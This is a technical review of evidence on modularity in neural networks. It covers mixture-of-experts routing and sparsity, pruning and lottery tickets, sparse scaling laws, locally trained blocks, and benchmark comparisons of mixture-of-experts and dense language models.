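Mixture-of-experts models usually activate only one or two experts in each layer, which could be too few for a task that combines many skills. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization*, trained models with eight experts per layer on puzzles that combined several of eight possible rules. They withheld a quarter of the rule combinations for testing. Models with one active expert did worst on the withheld combinations at every level of difficulty. Two active experts were enough for the easy puzzles, but for puzzles with four or more rules, the best number of active experts was roughly the number of rules.

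This result is a reason to activate more experts on hard combinations, but it is weak evidence that modules help. A model with four active experts does about twice as much expert computation on each token as a model with two, and that extra computation alone might explain the gain. If the pattern continued, a puzzle with eight rules would need all eight experts, and the router would no longer exclude any.

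Zhao and colleagues also changed the number of active experts in trained language models and had the models write short texts displaying one or more language skills. Mixtral-8×7B normally activates two of its eight experts. On texts combining four skills, its score for the share of skills displayed rose from 0 with two experts to 0.75 with four. But the results were erratic. When the texts had to display only one skill, going from two experts to three lowered the share of perfect texts from 100% to zero. The margins of error are about what only five test items per setting would produce, so these results add little to the evidence from the puzzle experiments.

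### Ordinary networks with enough variety

Networks without modules can also generalize to new combinations. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) trained standard fully connected networks on families of artificial tasks. As in Schug's earlier work on hypernetworks, each task combines a few modules from a fixed library. A library of 16 modules, combined three at a time with six possible strengths each, gives more than 120,000 tasks. The network receives an input and a description of the task, but nothing in its architecture corresponds to the library.

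Performance on withheld tasks improved with larger networks and more training tasks, and was almost perfect with enough of both. The number of training tasks needed for success grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so the networks were not just memorizing combinations. These results held whether the task description was a list of modules, a sentence or a set of examples, though some descriptions required larger networks.

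Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a standard network can approximate any task family of this kind with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorizing every task would take exponentially more capacity. In the experiments, training often found the efficient solution, though the proof does not guarantee that it will. In networks that generalized well, a linear formula could recover the task's components from the hidden units' activity. These networks represented the parts of the task without having a separate module for each one.

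Generalization depended on which combinations were in the training data. It suffered when some modules were rare or missing, or when the modules fell into groups that never mixed. If training combines module 1 only with module 2, and module 3 only with module 4, the data don't determine what modules 1 and 3 should do together. Redhardt and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any learner, so enforced modules would not remove it unless their design supplied the missing information.

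Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the diversity and amount of data separately for image models. They also found that generalization to new combinations depended on diversity rather than amount. Larger models do not always help either. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested earlier language models with up to 540 billion parameters on translating sentences into a formal notation. According to the summary in *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), larger fine-tuned models generally did no better on new combinations, and sometimes did worse.

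The evidence suggests that modules reduce the data needed for training but don't provide an ability that monolithic networks lack. Even on the hardest version of SQOOP, three of MAC's 15 runs generalized well, with about 0.5% error. MAC's average error fell from 14% with one partner per character to 9% with two and 0.5% with 18. The tree needed only one partner per character, and therefore far fewer training combinations. Redhardt and colleagues likewise conclude that architecture still matters for data efficiency, because transformers needed fewer training tasks than fully connected networks.

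A good modular design reduces the variety of combinations needed in training, and more examples of the same combinations can't replace that variety. This reduction could matter a great deal where some combinations are too rare to collect. But modules have succeeded most clearly on tasks whose structure the designers knew completely, and designers who know that much can often generate the missing combinations instead. For SQOOP, a short program can draw any pair of letters. For photographs and ordinary text, both the missing combinations and the correct module layout are harder to supply.

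## Training experiments that remove connections or block gradients

In several of the experiments described so far, the modular networks also had fewer connections than the networks they were compared with, or had parts that were trained separately. Either difference could affect the results by itself. Researchers have studied both restrictions in networks that weren't designed to be modular, which helps show how each one affects training.

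### Few connections without groups

In a sparse network, many of the weights stay at zero. Modular wiring is always somewhat sparse, but a sparse network need not have any groups. Splitting the 100-by-100 layer from the opening example into two blocks removes half of its 10,000 weights and gives a Q of 0.5. Removing 5,000 weights at random also leaves 5,000, but about 2,500 of those connect one half to the other. This is the number expected by chance, so Q for the same division is about zero.

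Random sparse wiring also mixes information from across the input within a few layers. Suppose each unit in a stack of 100-unit layers reads five random units from the layer below. A unit in the first layer depends on five of the 100 inputs, one in the second on about 23, one in the third on about 72, and one in the fourth on practically all of them. In a network of separate blocks, a unit at any depth depends only on inputs to its own block.

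Many sparse training methods use random wiring of this kind. *Sparse evolutionary Deep Learning with over one million artificial neurons* (2019) describes researchers' move from fixed wiring patterns to random graphs whose connections change during training. A benefit from such wiring is not evidence that modules help, and the wiring could also explain benefits that researchers credit to modules, as Ellefsen and colleagues acknowledged about their evolved networks.

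### Pruning and lottery tickets

Engineers usually make a sparse network by training a dense one, removing the smallest weights (pruning) and training the rest a little longer. They can also prune gradually during training, or train a sparse network from the start. Sparse training either keeps the same connections throughout (static) or regularly replaces weak connections with new ones (dynamic). Only pruning gives the optimizer a dense network for at least part of training.

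Pruning often removes most of the weights without reducing accuracy, but the resulting sparse networks are hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found an exception with this procedure:

1. Give a dense network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the smallest weights. The record of which connections remain is called the mask.
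4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values and train the sparse network by itself.

A sparse network that matches the dense one is called a "winning ticket". The procedure works better in rounds that each remove, for example, 20% of the remaining weights, which leaves 21% after seven rounds. In a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, a winning ticket of that size reached its lowest loss on held-out data 38% sooner than the dense network. Starting from new random weights, the same sparse network took 2.5 times as long as the winning ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate.

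A toy example shows why the starting weights can matter. Suppose a network must learn |x|, the size of a number without its sign, by adding the outputs of hidden units that each compute max(0, wx) with their own weight w. Two units with weights of 1 and −1 are enough. But a unit with a positive weight outputs zero for every negative x and gets no gradient there. If both weights start small and positive, they grow until they fit the positive numbers, and the network never learns the negative ones. Two random weights have the same sign half the time, whereas ten random weights all have the same sign once in 512 starts. An engineer can train ten units and keep one of each sign. Those two will succeed again from their original starting weights, but will fail half the time from new random ones.

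Frankle and Carbin conjecture that dense networks are easier to train than sparse ones because they contain more subnetworks that might happen to have good initial weights.

### Why sparse training from scratch falls short

The original procedure did not work as well in larger networks. Evci, Pedregosa and colleagues pruned ResNet-50, a standard image network, while training it on ImageNet photographs (*The Difficulty of Training Sparse Neural Networks*, 2019). With 80% of its weights removed, the network lost almost no accuracy. Training with the same mask from the start worked clearly worse, whether the weights began at their original values or at new ones.

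To find out why, Evci and colleagues measured the training loss along a straight line from a sparse random start to the pruned solution. The loss decreased along the whole line, but the optimizer didn't follow it. This may be because the line begins with a long, nearly flat stretch, and gradient descent follows the steepest slope at its current position.

Evci and colleagues then looked for a path from the poor solution to the pruned one. Along the straight line between them, the loss rose as high as that of an untrained network, and it also rose along curved paths that used only the permitted connections. When the removed weights could take nonzero values along the way, the researchers consistently found paths where the loss barely rose. The lack of those connections apparently trapped the network in the poor solution, though failing to find a sparse path without a rise in loss doesn't prove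 that none exists.

In a later paper, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, compared several ways to train ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights missing:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Dense | 76.75% |
| Lottery ticket, with weights reset to an early point in training | 75.75% |
| Dynamic, new connections where the gradient is largest | 74.41% |
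| Dynamic, new connections at random | 72.93% |
| Smaller dense network with about as many weights | 71.95% |
| Static, new random start | 70.58% |

The static network did worse than a dense network with about as many weights, so a shortage of weights can't fully explain its poor result. Letting the connections move made the sparse network do better than the dense one. The ticket did best of the sparse networks, but finding it required training a dense network first, and it learned nearly the same function as the pruned network it came from.

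Training can also suffer because the starting weights are too small. Their standard size is meant for units that are connected to the whole previous layer. If a unit is connected to only 5 units instead of 100, its input has a twentieth of the intended variance, and the signal gets weaker from layer to layer. Scaling each unit's weights to its actual number of inputs raised the accuracy of another image network, VGG-16, from 51.8% to 62.5%, slightly above the 61.8% of a small dense network. It did not change the final accuracy of ResNet-50, which rescales its signals anyway.

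A mask may also fail from a new start because it keeps the wrong units. The units in a layer have no fixed order, so two networks can learn similar units in different places. In the toy example, the third and seventh units might have opposite signs in one start and the same sign in another. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, trained a second dense network, matched its units to the first network's and rearranged the mask to fit. On a 100-class image dataset, at 90% sparsity, the ticket scored 75.35%. From the second network's early weights, the original mask scored 71.05% and the rearranged mask scored 72.48%. Rearranging the mask closed about a third of the gap, but it required training two dense networks.

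### Where the benefit of pruning comes from

Pruning sometimes improves accuracy on new data. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) attributed this partly to better training and only partly to the traditional explanation, that a smaller network has less capacity to fit noise. Pruning in rounds retrains the network after each removal, so the pruned network trains for much longer than the original. When they retrained VGG-16 on the same schedule without removing any weights, it generalized as well as pruned networks that kept more than 1% of their weights. At the sparsity with the best accuracy on new data, the pruned networks' training loss was no higher than the dense networks', so the benefit there came from better training.

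At higher sparsity, pruning can help by regularizing the network, which limits how closely it fits its training data. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving 15%, 30% or 60% of the training images random wrong labels. Pruning VGG-16 to the best sparsity improved its generalization by 5.2%, 16.1% and 34.6%, respectively. The dense network fitted the wrong labels almost as well as the right ones, while the pruned network fitted them much less well. Making the layers narrower had a similar effect, so this regularization doesn't require groups or even sparsity.

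A comparison between a modular network and a dense one therefore also needs a randomly sparse network with the same number of weights and the same training schedule as the modular one. Without this control, the effects of better training or regularization could be mistaken for a benefit of modules.

### Sparse language models

Large language models are a harder test for sparsity, because they usually train on so much text that they hardly overfit. Researchers predict their loss with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. A standard one is

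L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The other constants come from the fit.

Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, pruned language and image models during training and found that a given level of sparsity had the same effect as multiplying the number of remaining weights by a constant. Given the same data, a model with 75% of its weights removed performed like a dense model with about 2.2 times as many weights as it had left. It therefore performed better than a dense network of its final size but worse than the full network, which had four times as many weights. Training it also took more computation than training the smaller dense network, because training began with the full network.

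Sparsity helped less when the zeros had to follow a rigid pattern. When the language models had to keep exactly one weight in every group of four, which suits some hardware better than scattered zeros do, the multiplier fell from 2.16 to 1.62. A division into modules is a much more rigid pattern, so it might lose still more of the benefit unless it fit the data, but none of these scaling studies tested modular wiring.

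Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, found that the standard scaling law also covers pruning during training if N, the parameter count, is averaged over the whole run. Sparse and dense models with the same average, trained on the same data, reached about the same loss. On this evidence, sparsity neither helps nor harms learning for a given amount of computation, but it can make the finished model up to half the size of a dense model with equal loss. The best schedules trained densely for the first quarter of the computation and pruned over the next half. However, these computation figures count only the remaining weights. Current hardware can't skip scattered zeros efficiently, so training at 80% sparsity could actually take up to five times as much computation.

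Sparsity may be more useful when text is scarce and the model has to reread it. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, fitted a law to 500 runs of dynamic sparse training and replaced D with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and a larger R* means that repetition loses its value more slowly. R* was 4.4 for dense models and about 6.9 at 50% sparsity. By this formula, 16 passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over 5.3 times as much fresh text for a dense model, and 7.1 times as much for a sparse one.

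With unlimited computation, the lowest loss came at about 45–50% sparsity. Sparser models, at 60–75%, could match the best dense model with roughly an eighth to a tenth of the computation, again counting only nonzero weights. If the hardware processed the zeros too, an eightfold reduction at 60% sparsity would still be about threefold. Wu and colleagues suggest that sparse training helps because it spreads the updates over a larger pool of weights. Their method removes the smallest weights and adds new ones at random, so it does not favour groups.

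Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, found that dynamic training of language models made the loss jump whenever connections changed. The usual optimizer, Adam, sets the size of each step from a record of the weight's past gradients. A new connection has no such record, and at standard settings its first step is about 3.2 times the learning rate, however small its gradient. In a 350-million-parameter model that kept 10% of its weights, two existing dynamic methods had perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 29.0 and 29.9, worse than the 27.4 of static training. Phasing in the new connections and raising the overall learning rate lowered perplexity to 25.9.

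The gap to dense training also shrank as Xiao and colleagues made their models larger. At one billion parameters, their method reached a perplexity of 15.61, against 15.56 for a dense model in an earlier paper. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) found that a hardware-friendly form of sparsity slightly worsened the loss, and that the best remedy was to mix in dense training steps. However, the larger model needed more of them, with 3.5 dense steps for each sparse step at seven billion parameters, compared with one at one billion.

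The pruning results suggest that timing could also matter for modular wiring. Fixing the division from the start removes routes that the optimizer might need, so training densely at first and then gradually removing the connections between groups might work better.

### Blocking the error signal

Networks normally train by backpropagation, which calculates the error at the output and passes it back through every layer. The early layers therefore learn to produce what the later layers need. In local training, an engineer divides the network into consecutive blocks and gives each one its own loss, usually with a small temporary output network called an auxiliary head. Block k computes

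h_k = F_k(sg[h_(k−1)])

where sg, for "stop gradient", passes the previous block's output forwards but lets no error back. The purpose is mainly practical. Each machine can hold and train one block, which saves memory and communication.

However, a block may discard information that its own head can't use but later blocks need. Suppose the target is again the product of two random inputs of +1 or −1. The first block outputs h = ax₁ + bx₂, and its head predicts ch. The product doesn't correlate with either input, so the average squared error is 1 + c²(a² + b²), and local training can reduce it only by shrinking the weights. With backpropagation through both blocks, a nonlinear second block could compute the product as h²/2 − 1 from h = x₁ + x₂, and its error would train the first block to preserve both inputs.

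Researchers have largely overcome this problem on images. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) extended local training beyond small datasets. In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning* (2021), Wang, Ni and colleagues added a loss that encourages each block to preserve useful information. Their results were competitive with backpropagation on five image datasets while using less than 40% as much memory.

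Local training still works less well in deep networks. In *LocalProp* (2026), locally trained early blocks separated classes of images well, but later blocks soon stopped improving the separation, while full backpropagation kept gaining from extra depth. *The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) analyses an extreme case, the Forward-Forward algorithm, in which every layer has its own objective. All the layers change at once, so each layer's inputs keep shifting as it learns. Deeper layers also represent different inputs more and more alike, which leaves the next layer less information for telling them apart. The paper's proof about shifting inputs gives only an upper limit on the resulting error, though in its experiments the loss did fall quickly and then level off.

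The best measurements for language models come from Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models of about 125 and 400 million parameters in two or four blocks, with the same number of tokens as for backpropagation. The table gives the increase in loss per token, in nats:

| Auxiliary head | 125M, two blocks | 125M, four blocks | 400M, two blocks | 400M, four blocks |
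|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small feed-forward network | 0.046 | 0.132 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| Same, plus a transformer layer | 0.028 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.075 |
| Same, and the first block also predicts the token after next | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.027 | 0.062 |

An increase of 0.062 means that the model gives the correct token about 6% less probability on average. Better heads roughly halved the gap, but the best four-block version at 400 million parameters used 48% more training computation than backpropagation. The comparison doesn't adjust for this difference. Moon and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

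The losses of the separate blocks suggest that the gap arises because each block learned to predict the next token by itself and did little to prepare its output for the blocks above it. The first block's own predictions were almost as good as those of the whole network, and later blocks barely improved on them. Training the first block to predict two tokens ahead helped, but training every block to do so made the final loss worse. Another objective meant to preserve information about later text raised the gap to 0.154, because the block could satisfy it by tracking the position in the text and which document the text came from.

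*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) reports a gap of about 0.04 per byte in small byte-level models whose blocks learn to remove noise. An English token is about four bytes long, so the gap is roughly 0.16 per token.

Under local training, each block learns separately but still receives everything the previous block produces. The blocks didn't specialize, and if anything they duplicated one another's work. These results apply most directly to modules that are trained separately and must then work in sequence, like Castillo-Bolado and colleagues' sorting operations. They are much less relevant to mixtures of experts, in which the final loss normally trains every active expert along with the layers before and after it.

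## Language-model comparisons of mixture-of-experts and dense designs

Mixture-of-experts is the most common form of enforced modularity in large language models. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 among the flagship models that use it. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major frontier open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) released in 2025 and 2026 also uses it. Developers still release dense models, and Google's Gemma 4 family includes both kinds.

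Mixture-of-experts models are popular, but they store far more parameters than dense models that do the same amount of computation. Whether any advantage comes from the modules therefore depends on what a comparison holds fixed.

### The layer and its two parameter counts

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network with n smaller or equal ones, the experts, and adds a router. If a list of numbers x represents the token, the router multiplies it by a trained matrix W to get one score per expert:

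s = xᵀW

The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores, converts their scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds their outputs in those proportions:

g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

y = Σ_i g_i · FFN_i(x)

Both sums include only the k chosen experts. For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k = 2, the first expert gets a weight of 0.73 and the second 0.27. The model does not run the other two on this token.

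To prevent collapse, most developers add a load-balancing loss. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, give the standard version:

balancing loss = α · n · Σ_i f_i · p_i

Here f_i is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and p_i is the average probability that the router gives that expert before it discards all but the top k. Suppose each token goes to one of four experts. If the load is even, the sum times n is 4 × 4 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 1. If the router is certain and sends everything to one expert, the result is 4. Since f_i results from a yes-or-no choice, it has no useful gradient, so training adjusts p_i instead, lowering it most for the busiest experts. The constant α is small (0.05 in Ternovtsii and Bilak's models and 0.01 in Nakamura and colleagues') because the main purpose of training is still to predict text.

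Some recent models rely mainly on another method. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, add a bias to each expert's score when the router chooses experts, and raise that bias for experts that have received too few tokens. The weights g_i still come from the original scores, so the bias affects which experts run but not how much each one contributes.

A small example shows how much the total and active parameters can differ. Suppose each token is a list of 1,000 numbers. Attention then has about 4 million weights, and an expert with 1,000 hidden units has about 3 million, in three 1,000-by-1,000 matrices. The table compares one layer that activates two of its 16 experts with two dense layers, leaving out the router's 16,000 weights.

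| Layer | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, two of 16 experts active | 52 million | 10 million |
| Dense, same computation | 10 million | 10 million |
| Dense, same storage | 52 million | 52 million |

One of the Gemma 4 models is a mixture of experts with 25.2 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3.8 billion on each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer selects eight of 128 experts and always runs one more. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* compares this model with a dense model of 31 billion parameters from the same family. The mixture-of-experts model scores 82.6 against 85.2 on a broad knowledge test (MMLU-Pro), 77.1 against 80.0 on programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and 82.3 against 84.3 on graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). It is within three points on all three tests while using about an eighth as many parameters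 per token. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mixture-of-experts design, because the two models also differ in total size and other details.

### Equal training compute

Computation per token, active parameters and total parameters rise and fall roughly together in a dense model, but not in a mixture-of-experts model. In *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, Wan, Han and colleagues (2026) compared three designs that needed almost the same computation per token but stored from 5.28 to 10.02 billion parameters. A comparison that fixes only computation doesn't account for the extra storage.

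Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, fixed the total computation spent on training and varied model size and expert sparsity, the share of experts idle on each token. Training compute is roughly

C = 6 · N_a · D

where N_a is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For every value of C, the best loss fell steadily as the experts got sparser. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so the same compute covered more tokens. They therefore had both more storage and more data, and either could lower the loss without any help from modularity.

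In another analysis, Abnar and colleagues also fixed the total number of parameters, so greater sparsity left fewer of them active. The lowest loss often came at an intermediate level of sparsity. This optimal level was higher for larger models, and for the largest ones, loss always fell as sparsity increased.

Sarkar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, found the same steady improvement in a study with models of up to 79 billion total parameters. They define sparsity S as the share of parameters, rather than experts, that are idle on a token. Between about 0.5 and 0.98, the range they tested, sparser models reached a lower loss at every compute budget. Their scaling law adds two terms for sparsity to the standard formula:

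L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + j/[(1 − S)^δ · N^γ · G^η] + e

N is the total number of parameters, including idle ones, and G measures how finely the experts are split. The lowercase and Greek letters are constants fitted to the runs. Both terms containing S grow as S rises, so for a fixed number of stored parameters and tokens, leaving more of the model idle increases the loss.

Sparser models can reach a lower loss with the same training compute because they can train on more tokens. Take a model with five billion total parameters and G = 4. By this formula, cutting the active share from 50% to 10% raises the loss by about 0.05 on its own. But each token then takes a fifth as much compute, so the same compute budget covers 100 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, which lowers the loss by about 0.18.

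Part of this saving disappears on real hardware. A large mixture spreads its experts over many chips, which have to exchange tokens in every layer, and small experts use each chip inefficiently. Sarkar and colleagues' performance model predicts that, on 512 chips, the sparsest design would take 1.7 times as long as the densest for each unit of useful computation. When they fixed the hardware and training time (32 chips for five days), the maximum sparsity was no longer the best, and its predicted loss was 0.031 higher than at the best level. The 2026 review *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* also treats the best level of sparsity as depending on both the model and the hardware.

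### Equal parameters, compute and data

A developer with limited memory may care more about total parameter count. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compares mixtures and dense models with the same total parameters and training compute. The researchers first searched for a good architecture of each kind, then trained nearly 200 models of about two billion parameters and over 50 of about seven billion. They mainly varied the activation rate, the share of a model's parameters active on each token.

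Li and colleagues found that, at two billion parameters, mixtures beat the dense model only if their activation rate was between about 15% and 48%. The best rate was about 20% at both two billion and seven billion parameters. They concluded that the best rate doesn't depend on size, which conflicts with Abnar and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues suggest that Abnar and colleagues' larger models had too little training, since Li and colleagues' own training budgets were about nine and 30 times larger.

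The best two-billion-parameter mixture had an error 0.0064 bits per character lower than the dense model's, or about 0.02 nats per token at four characters per token. This difference is small, but it brings the mixture close to a dense model trained with twice the compute.

However, the mixture used less compute per token, so matching the dense model's total compute took 4.6 times as many tokens. To match the data as well, Li and colleagues trained the mixtures only on the dense model's dataset, repeating it until total compute was equal. Performance on held-out text declined only slightly, and the best mixtures still outperformed the dense model.

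The benchmark scores at seven billion parameters are less consistent. In this table, the dense model had about twice as much training compute as either mixture:

| Test | Dense, twice the compute | Mixture, fresh data | Mixture, repeated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 31.26 | 32.92 | 24.57 |
| Reading and arithmetic (DROP) | 32.32 | 35.13 | 30.93 |
| Varied hard tasks (BBH) | 58.02 | 60.01 | 56.07 |
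| Reasoning about stories (MuSR) | 35.98 | 35.58 | 48.94 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.34 | 15.54 | 11.22 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 22.56 | 21.34 | 21.95 |

With fresh data, the mixture did better than the dense model on four of these six tests with half the compute. With repeated data, it did worse on five, and its MMLU score was close to chance for a four-choice test, but it did far better on MuSR. Li and colleagues report that after fine-tuning, the mixtures trained on repeated data did best of all. Because the scores vary so much, they are weak evidence for ranking the designs.

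Li and colleagues conclude that any gain under these conditions must come from the architecture alone. That is fair for mixtures of experts as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of modules. The mixture made several times as many passes over the same dataset as the dense model, which its compute budget allowed only because most of its parameters were inactive.

The seven-billion-parameter dense baseline was also weaker than it could have been, because it trained on 68 billion tokens, or about ten per parameter, and the usual recommendation for dense models is about 20. A smaller dense model might have used that compute better, but it would not have matched the mixture in total size. This objection doesn't apply to the two-billion-parameter comparison, where the compute budget implies about 30 tokens per parameter.

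Li and colleagues also conjecture that modularity helps explain the best activation rate. If too few parameters are active, the model may not have enough to store knowledge effectively, and if too many are, the experts may specialize less. They leave testing this to later work. It is also unclear what experts specialize in. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) reports patterns that are hard for humans to interpret.

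### Memorization and reasoning

A single loss averages over many abilities, and adding parameters that need little extra compute may help some of them more than others. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mixture of Parrots* that extra experts help a model memorize facts more than they help it reason.

In Jelassi and colleagues' theoretical example of reasoning, the task is to decide whether a network of points contains a two-step path from a given start to a given end, which means checking whether any point is a neighbour of both. In a transformer with a single layer, attention has to pack information about both sets of neighbours into one list of numbers, and the expert receives only that list. If the list is too short, no expert can recover what attention left out. They prove that the necessary length, which is the model's width, grows almost in proportion to the number of points.

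Adding experts doesn't make the list longer. A layer's parameter count grows with the square of its width, so a mixture of 64 experts with the same total parameters as a dense layer is only about an eighth as wide. With enough experts, the mixture becomes too narrow to solve a problem that the dense layer can solve. This limit comes from the width rather than the division into experts, because the proof allows any function after the attention step, and an equally narrow dense model would fail too. The theorem also covers only one layer, whereas real models have dozens.

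In the paper's memorization example, a model must learn arbitrary yes-or-no labels for n random sequences. A dense model needs about n parameters, all of them active for every input. A mixture needs a similar total, but it can divide the sequences among its experts and activate only about √(n·m) parameters, where m is the width. With a million sequences and a width of 100, the mixture activates on the order of 10,000 parameters instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

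Jelassi and colleagues then trained small models on two artificial tasks. In the first, the models memorized phone books with up to three million made-up names and numbers. The largest book a model could recall with 90% accuracy depended on its total number of parameters, regardless of how many were active. One mixture-of-experts model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. In the second task, the models learned to find shortest paths from a million examples and were tested on new graphs with 50 nodes. Active parameters predicted accuracy much better on this task, and adding experts improved it little.

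Language models trained on about 65 billion tokens showed a similar pattern. Mixtures did about as well as dense models with the same total parameters on questions about world knowledge, but worse on commonsense and mathematics tests. Above 159 million parameters, the mixtures also had a larger performance gap between mathematics problems seen in training and new ones, which suggests that they relied more on memorization.

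Jelassi and colleagues also compared mixture-of-experts and dense models with the same perplexity instead of the same size. The two did about equally well on reasoning, and the mixtures did better on knowledge. These results do not show that experts damage reasoning. Adding experts improved both abilities, but it improved reasoning less than the total parameter count would suggest. A dense model with the same total parameter count also does far more computation per token, so it should have an advantage.

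Nakamura and colleagues found that adding experts can make a model's reasoning worse in absolute terms. They trained many mixture-of-experts models on the same 125 billion tokens, about 65% of which came from mathematics and scientific texts. The models had widths of 512, 1,024 or 2,048, with 8 to 256 experts per layer and 2 to 16 active experts per token.

With the width and the number of active experts fixed, models with more experts always had a lower loss on ordinary text. They also did better on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the loss on the correct answers fell and then rose as the number of experts grew, even though the loss on ordinary text was still falling. Accuracy on GSM8K also stopped improving and sometimes declined.

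The turning point depended on the ratio of training tokens to total parameters. Reasoning was best at a ratio of about 20, which is about six billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that with more parameters than this, the experts run short of data. Each expert trains on an average of 31 billion tokens if the router activates two of eight experts per token, but only about one billion if it activates two of 256. That may be enough to store facts but not to learn a general method. The same loss of shared practice is why transfer is an argument against separate modules, although Nakamura and colleagues did not directly test whether the experts were relearning the same skills.

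The best level of sparsity also depended on the amount of computation per token. Sparser models did better even on mathematics when few parameters were active. Among models with many active parameters, denser mixtures did better on mathematics, while sparser ones kept their lead on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. Separate models trained mostly on Python code showed the same reversal on two programming tests.

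Nakamura and colleagues tested two ways of improving the models' accuracy after training. In one experiment, they had each model answer every GSM8K question 128 times and took the most common answer. In another, they trained the models further on GSM8K problems by reinforcement learning. Both methods raised accuracy, but the models with too many parameters for their data still trailed. Abnar and colleagues report that working step by step helped mixtures more than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. The two findings are compatible, since a method can help mixtures in general without closing the gap between sparser and less sparse ones.

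The U-shaped curve may not be a fixed limit. Nakamura and colleagues trained every model on the same 125 billion tokens, so adding parameters left less data for each one. They expect the best design for reasoning to be sparser with more data. They also produced a similar gap between training loss and mathematics scores by changing the learning rate or the starting weights, so sparsity is not the only possible cause of the gap.

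The studies also disagree about whether mixtures reason worse than dense models with the same loss. Jelassi and colleagues found no difference. Abnar and colleagues found no difference on most kinds of test, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension, perhaps because they do less computation per token. Total parameters seem to mainly determine how much a model can remember, while reasoning also seems to require enough active parameters and data.

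### Stored capacity or division into modules

A dense layer uses every weight on every token, so it can't store more without also computing more. A designer who wants to use only part of a network for each token has to divide it into pieces and choose among them. The division might therefore help only by letting the network store more without computing more, in which case it would hardly matter which pieces process which tokens.

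In the phone-book task, a model can store a given number in any of its experts, provided that the router always sends the corresponding name to that expert. The names could be divided alphabetically or arbitrarily. The experts act more as storage than as specialists, so the success of such a system is no evidence that networks generalize better when their modules match the parts of a task.

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train mixtures with the same total parameters, active parameters, tokens and compute, varying only how the router divides the work. If a fixed arbitrary division did as well as a learned one, stored capacity would explain the benefit. If the learned division did better, especially on new combinations of familiar skills, the modules themselves would explain part of the benefit.

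Ternovtsii and Bilak ran a small version of this experiment, without the test on new combinations. They trained models with about 80 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. Each mixture layer had up to 1,024 tiny experts, and the standard designs activated 12 hidden units for each token.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Dense, same total parameters | 29.36 |
| Mixture, standard learned router | 32.76 |
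| Mixture, five designs with smaller learned routers | 33.93–34.72 |
| Dense, same number of active hidden units | 34.49 |
| Mixture, random routing that never changes | 35.03 |
| Mixture, routing by a fixed rule | 36.04 |

The mixtures with arbitrary routing did slightly worse than a dense network without their extra stored capacity, so that capacity was evidently not enough in this case. Learning where to send each token helped, but only a little, and the learned routers' advantage over the small dense network is hard to interpret because the models did not really use equal computation. The standard router has about 40 times as many weights per layer as the 12 active units. Ternovtsii and Bilak also ran each type of arbitrary routing only once, and experts this small may behave differently from the large ones in leading models.

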